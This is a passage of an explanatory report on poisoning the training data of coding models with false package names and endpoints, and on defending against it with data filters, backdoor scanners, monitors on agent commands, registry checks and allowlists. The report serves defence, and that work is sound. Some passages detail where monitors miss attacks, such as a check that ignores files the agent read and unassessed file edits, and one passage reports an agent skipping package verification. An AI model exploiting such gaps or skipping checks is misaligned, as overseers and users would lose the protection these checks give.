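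Registering an invented package name can influence training even if no page that mentions it is in the training data. Churilov discusses a 2026 method, developed by Spracklen and others, that trains models to stop inventing package names and uses the registry to decide which names are wrong. Once somebody registers an invented name, the registry lists it as valid and the method no longer corrects it. About 1% of the names were registered within six months, so this would affect few of them so far, but one of those few could be a malicious package.

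## How planted facts can be detected in data and in models

A registry lookup can expose an invented package name until somebody registers it. There is no public list of correct endpoints or settings, so a developer has to look for planted ones in the training corpus or the trained model. How the developer searches also depends on whether they already know which string to look for.

| | Known string | Unknown string |
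|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Search for the string | Filter out suspicious text, check where documents came from, or rewrite everything |
| Trained model | Ask questions that should elicit the string, or test whether the model saw it in training | Scan the model for behaviour that ordinary training doesn't explain |

### Why small counts are hard to filter

Suppose that a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 planted ones, and that a filter catches 99% of planted documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. The filter flags about 248 planted documents and 100,000 clean ones, and leaves two or three planted documents in the corpus. Only about one flagged document in 400 is planted, because the corpus contains 400,000 clean documents for every planted one.

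Deleting every document the filter flags would remove only 0.1% of the corpus, but the clean documents lost may not be a random sample. A filter that flags unfamiliar addresses would tend to remove the official documentation of small services, which contains their true addresses. Reviewing the flagged documents by hand would avoid this and might reveal where the planted ones came from, but it would take nearly 1,700 hours at one minute per document.

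Two or three remaining documents may not matter, since even 100 had no effect in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues nevertheless argue that filters need near-perfect recall, which is the fraction of planted documents a filter catches. The planted text in their main runs came to roughly 500,000 short documents, of which a filter with 99% recall would leave about 5,000. A developer doesn't know in advance how many documents have been planted, and so can't tell what recall is enough. The average of two or three is also misleading if the planted documents resemble each other, because the filter may then catch nearly all of them or hardly any.

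A recall of 99% is a generous assumption. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors on fine-tuning data with planted examples, running each on the requests alone, the answers alone, and both together. Most of these nine configurations found none of the planted examples. The best one missed most of them and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect and F1 combines recall with precision (the fraction of flagged examples that are planted). The planted examples read like ordinary questions and answers on the subject, and a tutorial with one wrong address would look just as normal.

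However, F1 scores from small datasets don't carry over to a web corpus. The hypothetical filter with 99% recall would have an F1 of only 0.005 there, because so few of the documents it flags are planted.

### Searching for a known string

A planted string is much easier to find when the developer already knows it. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues removed documents from their corpus that matched the texts they inserted. These made up less than 0.002% of the documents, and a manual check found few mistakes. They left out some short texts because a search for them could return many accidental matches. A timeout of 3000 is likewise not distinctive enough to search for, unlike a full web address.

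A developer could search the training data for every address on the public scam lists that the Scam2Prompt audit started from. This would find only addresses that somebody had already reported, and some matches would be pages that warn about the scam. A developer who searches before training can delete the matching pages. After training, a match shows only that the model was trained on the address, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* notes that repairing the model may require retraining it from scratch.

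### Where a document came from

A record of origin shows where and when a developer collected a document. For code, it can also include the repository, the commit and the account that made the commit. Hu and colleagues argue that the origin of pretraining data should count as part of an agent's security. They suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight in training.

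Such records narrow the filter's search. Suppose they show that all 250 planted documents must be among one million pages from recently created accounts. The same filter would then flag 248 planted documents and about 1,000 clean ones, so about one in five flagged documents would be planted. Records also show whether 40 pages have 40 authors or one, and a reviewer who finds one false page can use them to find everything else from the same account.

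The origin of data is weak evidence of its accuracy, though. The invented package react-codeshift came from a widely copied repository, and the 120 files that named unregistered packages or domains were on companies' own websites. A filter that accepts anything from an established source would have let all of them through.

Origin records are most useful when a developer can also trace a model's output back to its training data. *OLMoTrace*, from the Allen Institute for AI, finds the documents that contain the same words as an output, and the records would then show who published them. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) uses counts of the tokens that follow a given phrase in the corpus. Suppose the words that introduce the weather service's address occur 50 times, followed by `data` 40 times and `api` 10 times. If the model gives `data`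 a probability of about 80%, the corpus is a plausible explanation. If it gives a much higher probability to a token that never follows those words in the corpus, it probably guessed the address or learned it from some other context.

Tracing has to start from an output that somebody already suspects. A developer can use it to explain a false address after a user reports it, but not to decide which of a model's millions of possible answers to check.

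### Rewriting the training text

One defence works without identifying the planted documents. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every fine-tuning example before training, guided by similar examples retrieved from a collection of harmless text. They tested this on five backdoors in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with rewriting without the harmless examples and with two earlier defences: CROW, which changes the fine-tuning procedure, and CleanGen, which screens tokens while the finished model is writing.

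| Defence | Average attack success rate | Total time in one test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Rewriting with harmless examples increased the total time by 38.5% but did not make the models less capable. When Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean dataset and trained models on it, average performance on seven benchmarks stayed the same or rose by up to 2.4%, depending on the model. However, the attack still succeeded 30.7% of the time.

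They also tested planted examples without a trigger, which are closer to a false endpoint. Of 5,000 training examples, 2% taught the model to comply with harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 2.1% of such requests before this training and 72.0% afterwards. With rewriting, it complied with 33.4%.

The method probably works less well on false addresses, because a rewriting model can recognise and replace a harmful answer, but a tutorial with a false address already looks harmless. Halloran and Bhatt prove that showing the rewriting model harmless examples makes a harmless result more likely, but their proof doesn't cover whether the result is true. The model could correct the address only if it had already learned the true one or the retrieved examples contained it. When other researchers rewrote web pages, about two thirds of the planted claims survived.

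Rewriting the data could also take more compute in pretraining. The fine-tuning runs went through the data five times, so each rewritten example was used five times. Pretraining usually goes through most of its data about once, and the corpus is much larger.

### Why ordinary benchmarks show nothing

A benchmark averages a model's performance over many ordinary requests, so it can't reveal a behaviour that ordinary requests don't trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues tested their poisoned agents on 18 benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter agents averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original model. The smaller agents scored about 6 points below their original model, but so did a model fine-tuned only on the clean conversations, so the drop didn't indicate planting.

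They also compared poisoned and clean models on four tests of truthfulness, bias and safety. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly, the models with 8 billion parameters differed by at most 0.3 points. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that TruthfulQA accuracy shifted by up to 10%. It fell in models that complied with harmful requests after a cue, and rose in models that had learned to write negatively after a cue or about a particular person. Scores on three other benchmarks shifted by no more than about 2.5%.

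The two results are compatible if the planted behaviour affects how a model answers questions in one study and only adds a command in the other. A false endpoint is more like the added command. In any case, detecting the shift in *ToxScreen* requires a comparison with the same model fine-tuned without planted examples, which an outside auditor rarely has.

Standard benchmarks miss a false endpoint without a trigger because none of them includes a question about the address of an obscure weather service. A tester who did ask for the address would need the service's own documentation to recognise the answer as false.

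### What membership tests reveal

A membership test estimates whether a text was in a model's training data. The basic version compares losses. In *Hubble*, this separated seen from unseen texts almost perfectly when the seen texts appeared 64 times in the training data, but hardly at all when they appeared once. Wei and colleagues tried three other tests on the same 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens. The most effective was generally Min-K%++, which uses only the tokens the model gave the lowest probability and adjusts for how predictable the text was at each point. The table gives its scores on the same scale as the earlier loss comparison, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

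| Copies in training | Book passages | Biographies | Benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

At four copies, Min-K%++ scored 0.73 on benchmark questions and the basic test scored 0.63. On texts with 64 or more copies, Min-K%++ did slightly worse than the basic test, which Wei and colleagues describe as surprising. With one copy, even the better test is wrong more than 40% of the time.

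A membership test can confirm that a model saw a heavily repeated string, but it can't rule out that the model saw a rare one. An address would probably be harder to test than a whole passage, because a dozen tokens provide less evidence. The tester also needs the model's token probabilities and comparable strings that were certainly not in the training data, which are easy to invent for an address. A positive result doesn't show that the model would give users the address, so the tester should also ask for it in the ways that users would.

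### Scanning for unknown triggers

Several tools from 2026 look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on memorization. When given only the special markers of its chat format, a backdoored model tends to output pieces of the planted examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these outputs, picks out recurring strings and tests each one. A real trigger usually draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer unusually predictable. Parts of the trigger can often activate the backdoor too.

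According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger in most of six models that wrote insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. Microsoft says the method needs access to the model's weights and works best when the planted output is fixed. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters.

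In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried Microsoft's approach on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorization. Their method instead compares a suspect model with a public one. They use about 10,000 ordinary prompts to train the public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then give both models new prompts and look for the subjects on which their activations differ most.

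The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts in this way for each suspect model. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups all come first, the rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The ranking gives an auditor a short list of subjects to investigate, though it doesn't identify the trigger. The test somewhat favoured the method because the researchers had asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers, but they argue that any large collection of prompts would include such subjects.

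Hughes and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows which behaviour to worry about but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. They added the true trigger and each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts, then ranked the trigger and the tokens by how often the behaviour followed. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. In one of those 14, however, 97% of the random tokens also produced the behaviour, so ranking first was no evidence that a token was the trigger. Three methods that searched for a trigger by optimising the prompt never found it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method they tested reliably finds every backdoor.

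A planted fact usually has no trigger, so searching for one doesn't help. Comparing the suspect model's activations with those of the public model might still point to the subject of the planted fact, but the two would also differ wherever the suspect model had learned an obscure true fact. None of these scanners can distinguish a false address from a true one without outside information.

### Checking what an agent does

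Detecting a backdoor when it activates differs from finding its trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a simple classifier that predicted planted misbehaviour from a model's activations almost perfectly in controlled tests. Halloran and Bhatt cite later work in which such detection was unreliable and depended heavily on the share of planted examples.

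Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before an agent runs it and needs no access to the agent's model. A classifier with 66 million parameters first labels the command safe, suspicious or critical in about 4 milliseconds. Critical commands go to a 2-billion-parameter language model, which uses the conversation to assess whether the user's request justifies them. On 10,007 commands, the monitor flagged every malicious one and 1.73% of the legitimate ones, with an average delay of about half a second.

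The second step keeps the false-alarm rate low. The classifier alone also caught every malicious command, but it flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Replacing the judge with OpenAI's gpt-5-nano lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.67% but took nearly four times as long. A smaller open model with 0.8 billion parameters let through two malicious commands that the classifier had caught.

The 100% detection rate is for a single attack, because every malicious command was the same upload of the user's credentials, placed in different conversations. The classifier had not seen this command in training, which is encouraging, but the test doesn't show how many other kinds of attack the monitor can catch. The false-alarm rate reflects more varied work, since the legitimate commands included thousands of different ones. Malicious commands are also much rarer in normal use than in the test. If one command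 in 10,000 were malicious, the monitor would flag it along with about 173 legitimate ones.

A false dependency might be harder for such a monitor to detect, because installing a package is often what the task requires, unlike uploading credentials, which is suspicious whatever the user asked for. A judge that reads only the conversation can't detect that the package name is wrong.

Pallakonda and colleagues also tested two methods that examine the model. In one, they raised the temperature, which makes a model choose less probable tokens more often, and gave their poisoned agents ordinary requests without the trigger. At the highest setting, 2% to 4% of the answers contained the planted command, compared with at most 0.6% at the lowest. A clean model never produced it in 12,000 attempts. The researchers recognised the command because they had planted it, so an auditor would need another way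 to tell which unusual commands were malicious.

For the other method, Pallakonda and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved the weights from the original model. The largest shift was 2.2 times as great in the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model as in one fine-tuned on clean data, and about 1.5 times as great with 8 billion parameters. This comparison requires training a clean model by the same recipe, which is feasible for fine-tuning. For a fact planted in pretraining, the developer would have to pretrain a second model on data known to be clean, and a developer with such data would not need the test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) also looks for evidence in the weights.

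### Relying on detection before release

Inspection has a clear advantage because, as Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker has to choose the planted text first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the trained model. The defender can repeat this whenever a better method or a new list of scam addresses appears. Removing a false address before training keeps it from reaching any user through the model's weights, whereas a check made during use has to succeed separately for every user.

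Anyone inspecting data or a model before release has to find nearly everything that was planted, often without knowing what to look for. Souly and colleagues call for defences that still work when the number of planted examples stays small and constant as the corpus grows. Hu and colleagues doubt that developers can guarantee clean data and consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect.

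The result of an inspection can also depend on its date. A registry lookup in December 2025 would have shown that react-codeshift did not exist, but a lookup after its registration in January 2026 would have found it.

Inspecting a model's training data or weights cannot detect facts that an agent takes from pages it reads during a task. The fraudulent address in the 2024 theft probably came from a web search. If so, inspecting ChatGPT's training data or weights would not have found it.

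## What trust in a coding agent can rest on

A developer who can't inspect a model's training data still has to decide whether to use the code it writes. Many developers trust an agent because it has solved hard problems before. That is reasonable for program logic, but much less so for an address or a package name, which an agent can't work out by skill alone.

Whether a model gives the correct address for an obscure weather service depends on what its training data happened to contain about that service. General ability is an average over many tasks, so a model that gets 95 of 100 programming tasks right doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of getting that address right.

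### When the code works

A capable model can write code that runs but contains the wrong address. The model's capability and a successful run are therefore not enough to show that the address is right, though people usually assume they are.

Larger models retain rarer strings, so a capable model is more likely than a weak one to know the true address of an obscure service, but also more likely to have retained a false one. Ability tests don't distinguish a model that learned the true address from one that learned a false one, since the poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained performed about as well as clean ones.

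Running the code is a better test, but it mainly catches accidental errors. Suppose a model supplies 100 addresses, of which 90 are right, eight lead nowhere and two lead to a stranger's server that answers as expected. Running the code exposes the eight, which cuts the share of false addresses from 10% to about 2% (2 of 92), but it misses the two dangerous ones. The trading script in the 2024 theft did its damage only after the victim had debugged it until it ran.

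Passing tests is also weak evidence that a dependency is safe, because a program can pass all its tests with a vulnerable version installed. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The gap between agents and people is hard to interpret because they may have been doing different work.

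### What reviewers notice in a suggestion

Few experiments have put poisoned suggestions in front of working programmers. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which 30 professional developers from three companies worked on three short Python tasks. Ten used a tool that writes code from a description, ten used a completion tool, and ten had no assistant. The participants didn't know that the researchers had trained the model behind both tools to suggest insecure code for these tasks.

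The table gives the share of participants whose finished code had each flaw. The figures in brackets are the share who took the flaw from the tool.

| Flaw | Tool that writes code from a description | Completion tool | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Unsafe database query | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
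| Unsafe system command | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Each group had ten people, so one person shifts a figure by ten points. Developers without an assistant wrote the unsafe database query just as often, but for the other three flaws, the difference between the first and last columns is large. Most people with the completion tool first looked for code on the web, so they had less use for its suggestions. Those with the other tool mostly skimmed the code it wrote, and several only checked that the output was right.

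Security knowledge helped less than one might hope. Four people in each group worked in cybersecurity, and two of the four who had the code-writing tool accepted all four flaws. A third rejected most of the tool's code, but explained afterwards that they had doubted the tool worked and that code from a reliable tool would have been fine to use. Even this specialist treated a tool's competence as evidence that its code was correct.

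Anyone who knew what to look for could see these flaws. A false endpoint is harder to spot, because `data.weather.example` looks as plausible as `api.weather.example`. Reviewers also may not be looking for one. When Oh and colleagues emailed the participants of a separate survey of 238 students and developers, 91.9% of those who answered had not heard of poisoning attacks on coding tools.

### What people approve

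Agents run commands as well as write code, so their commands need review too. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) drew on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 experienced developers, and found that these developers kept control of agents rather than simply trusting what they produced.

However, people who carefully review an agent's code don't always check its actions as closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The most common such action was access to the internet and outside services, which 36% of all respondents often approved without looking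 closely. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code.

Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear of more incidents and approve more commands. The data are self-reported and come from volunteers.

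*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) measured behaviour directly and found worse results. In its experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

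Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for the automated check, and testers in an artificial project have less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Real users, though, approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that people exercise judgement when the question is worth their time. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a similar pattern in Anthropic's usage data, where experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often. Someone watching for odd behaviour may well stop an agent that deletes files but miss a wrong package name, which doesn't look odd.

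Trust in a coding agent can't rest on asking it to be careful either. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that coding agents follow written installation instructions without questioning a package's name, source or version. One agent installed a package with a misspelt name and, when later asked whether it had verified the package, listed the checks it had skipped.

### A new package and a new endpoint

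Some checks work even when nobody knows what has been planted. Suppose a farmer asks an agent to add rainfall forecasts to an irrigation program. The agent proposes to install `example-weather-connector` and writes the endpoint `data.weather.example` into the program. The farmer doesn't know that the weather service's real package is `example-weather-client` and its real endpoint is `api.weather.example`.

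| Check | What it catches here | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | The package, as long as nobody has registered the name | The package after registration, and the endpoint | One query per name |
| Minimum package age | The package in its first days on the registry | The package once it is old enough | Later updates, including security fixes |
| Publisher and official documentation | A package or endpoint the weather service doesn't mention | A hijacked publisher's account, or a mistake in the documentation | Some minutes for each new name |
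| Pinned version | A harmful later release of the package | A package that was wrong from the start | Somebody has to approve updates |
| List of approved addresses | Any endpoint that isn't on the list | An address somebody approved by mistake | A decision for every new service |
| Sandbox | Harm to the farmer's own machine while the agent works | The false endpoint once the program runs elsewhere | Setting up access for each task |
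| Limited credentials | Nothing, but they reduce what a thief can take | Data the program has to send anyway | Separate test accounts and keys |
| Approval of commands | An installation that the reviewer questions | An endpoint inside an ordinary file edit | Interruptions and false alarms |

The registry lookup shows how a check can stop working without anyone noticing. While nobody has registered `example-weather-connector`, the lookup fails and the farmer learns that something is wrong. If a stranger then registers the name, the lookup succeeds, even though the package still doesn't belong to the weather service. The farmer therefore gets a warning when the mistake can only cause an error message, but not once it could be dangerous. Checking whether a domain exists has the same weakness.

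### Keeping a model to names that exist

Checking that a package exists takes little effort and removes many errors. The most thorough version is PackMonitor, by Liu and colleagues, which runs the check as the model writes. It holds a list of 706,618 package names from PyPI. When the model writes an installation command, PackMonitor works out before each token which listed names are still possible, and sets the probability of any token that fits none of them to zero. If `example-weather-client` were the only listed name beginning with `example-weather-c`, a model that had written `example-weather-c` could complete it as `example-weather-client` but not as `example-weather-connector`.

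Between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages that five open models recommended without PackMonitor did not exist. When the models used PackMonitor, every package they recommended was on the list. It added 0.06 to 0.58 seconds to an average answer and did not change the models' scores on a standard programming test. Retraining a model to avoid invented names was less effective and made the model much worse at programming. In one comparison, retraining lowered the rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the model's score on the programming test fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

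The rate of zero means only that the package names exist. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the packages suit the request, and a model that can't write an invented name may write the name of an unrelated real package instead. They tested only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not files that list a project's dependencies or the work of agents. The protection also depends on how recent the list of packages is. Once a stranger has registered `example-weather-connector` and somebody updates the list, PackMonitor allows the name. An older list would block it, along with every legitimate package released since.

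In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) tried to cover names that somebody has already registered. Their detector reads the import statements in finished Python code and estimates the probability that each name is invented or suspicious. They tested it on 1,734 programs written by six models. None of the 1,134 programs for ordinary tasks imported a nonexistent package. That is far below the rates Churilov found, perhaps because these tasks relied on well-known libraries. Of the other 600 programs, which answered requests for obscure or made-up libraries, 244 contained an invented import.

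Using the registry alone, the detector flagged 225 programs, of which 95.6% had invented imports. It found 88.1% of all the programs with invented imports. A plain lookup would have scored 100% on both measures, but only because the researchers had used the same lookup to decide which names were invented.

The detector then checked how recently each package had been registered, how many releases it had, and whether it named an author. This added ten flags, all for two real packages that were less than six months old and listed no author. The detector gave them a probability of about 0.30, which is meant to prompt a second look rather than block anything. The researchers chose that number by judgement, not from data on malicious packages. They don't claim that either package is harmful, and they counted all ten flags as false alarms, which lowered the share of correct flags to 91.5%. The detector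 can therefore flag a young package that a lookup passes, but it is unknown whether it can tell a dangerous package from one that is only new.

### Age, ownership and versions

A simpler way to use a package's age is to wait before installing a new version. Some package managers, including npm and uv, can refuse any version released in the last few days, which gives other people time to find malware in it. In July 2025, GitHub added a similar delay to Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to a project's dependencies. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot had adopted the delay by the end of April 2026, and that most of them chose seven days.

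Dependabot's delay applies to updates, so an agent installing a new package needs the package manager's own delay setting. A week's delay works only if somebody finds the problem within that week. It would have kept react-codeshift out of a project for seven days after the package was registered in January 2026, but not in February. The delay also holds back fixes for real vulnerabilities unless the developer exempts them.

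Checking who publishes a package catches lookalikes that a delay eventually lets through. In the example, the farmer would start from the weather service's own website and see which package it links to. The check fails when an attacker takes over a legitimate account, as happened in March 2026 with axios, a popular npm package, though a delay can help in that case. Neither helps much if the official page names the wrong package, as some companies' files for AI systems did.

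Checking every new package by hand may be practical. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that roughly 350 of 26,760 agent pull requests (1.3%) added a dependency. Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 additions in 33,596 agent pull requests from a related dataset. Either a few of those requests added many packages at once or the two studies define an addition differently. In both cases, the work would be less evenly spread than one would expect from the 1.3% figure.

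When agents in Twist and Zhang's study did add a dependency, they specified a version 75% of the time. An exact version protects a project from a harmful later release. But if the package name is wrong, as with `example-weather-connector`, pinning the version only ensures that everyone who works on the program installs the same wrong package.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

There is no public list of correct endpoints, so an organisation has to make its own list of addresses that its programs may contact. A program limited to this list could not reach `data.weather.example`. It also could not reach `api.weather.example` until somebody approved it, and that person would have to find out which address was right.

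Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that draws a similar boundary. By default, the check trusts only the repository the agent is working in, and users can add their own domains and services. A model assesses each risky command before it runs. In Anthropic's tests, the check mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower.

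The check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the files and web pages the agent has read, so it can't distinguish a name the agent found in a document from one it made up. Anthropic left out this material to keep hostile text from influencing the decision. The check also lets agents edit files inside the project without assessment, since developers can review those changes later. In the farmer's case, it would probably assess the installation of a new package but leave the edit that writes the false endpoint into the program to whoever reviews the code.

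A sandbox keeps the agent's commands away from the rest of the machine, which limits the damage if every other check fails. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A sandbox also protects only the environment where the agent works, so the irrigation program would still contact the false endpoint every day once it ran outside the sandbox.

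Limited credentials still help after that. If the program holds a key that can only read weather forecasts, the owner of the false server gains little by stealing it. But the server could flood the fields by returning false forecasts.

### Whether the origin of training data still matters

One could conclude that users of an agent don't need to worry about its training data, because a check on a package works the same whether the name came from the model's weights, a web page, a wrong guess or a colleague's mistake. People also choose the wrong package. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* cites 1.7 million downloads a month of an obsolete Python package by developers who wanted a different one with a similar name. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommend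 assessing the security of all code before it is used, whoever or whatever wrote it.

The same report criticises how little developers disclose about training data, and argues that security should not be left to users alone. It predicts that large, well-funded organisations will cope better than small ones. A bank can maintain a list of approved addresses and employ somebody to review each new package, but the farmer probably can't. Users like the farmer therefore depend more on developers to treat the origin of training data as a security issue, as Hu and colleagues recommend.

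For packages and endpoints, checking at the point of use is a stronger basis for trust than vetting the training data, because a user can consult the official source but can't inspect the corpus. The check is weaker when another model does it. If both models learned the same false address from the same public pages, the second will approve what the first wrote, so its agreement adds almost nothing. The second model has to look up the address in an independent source.

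Configuration values are the hardest to check. A setting has no registered owner, and a program with `station_timeout = 3000` may run for months before a weather station fails and anyone notices the delay. A user could compare every value with the documentation, but a program may contain hundreds of them, and most look unimportant. Users therefore depend much more on what the model learned about these values, and so on how carefully the developer chose its training data.
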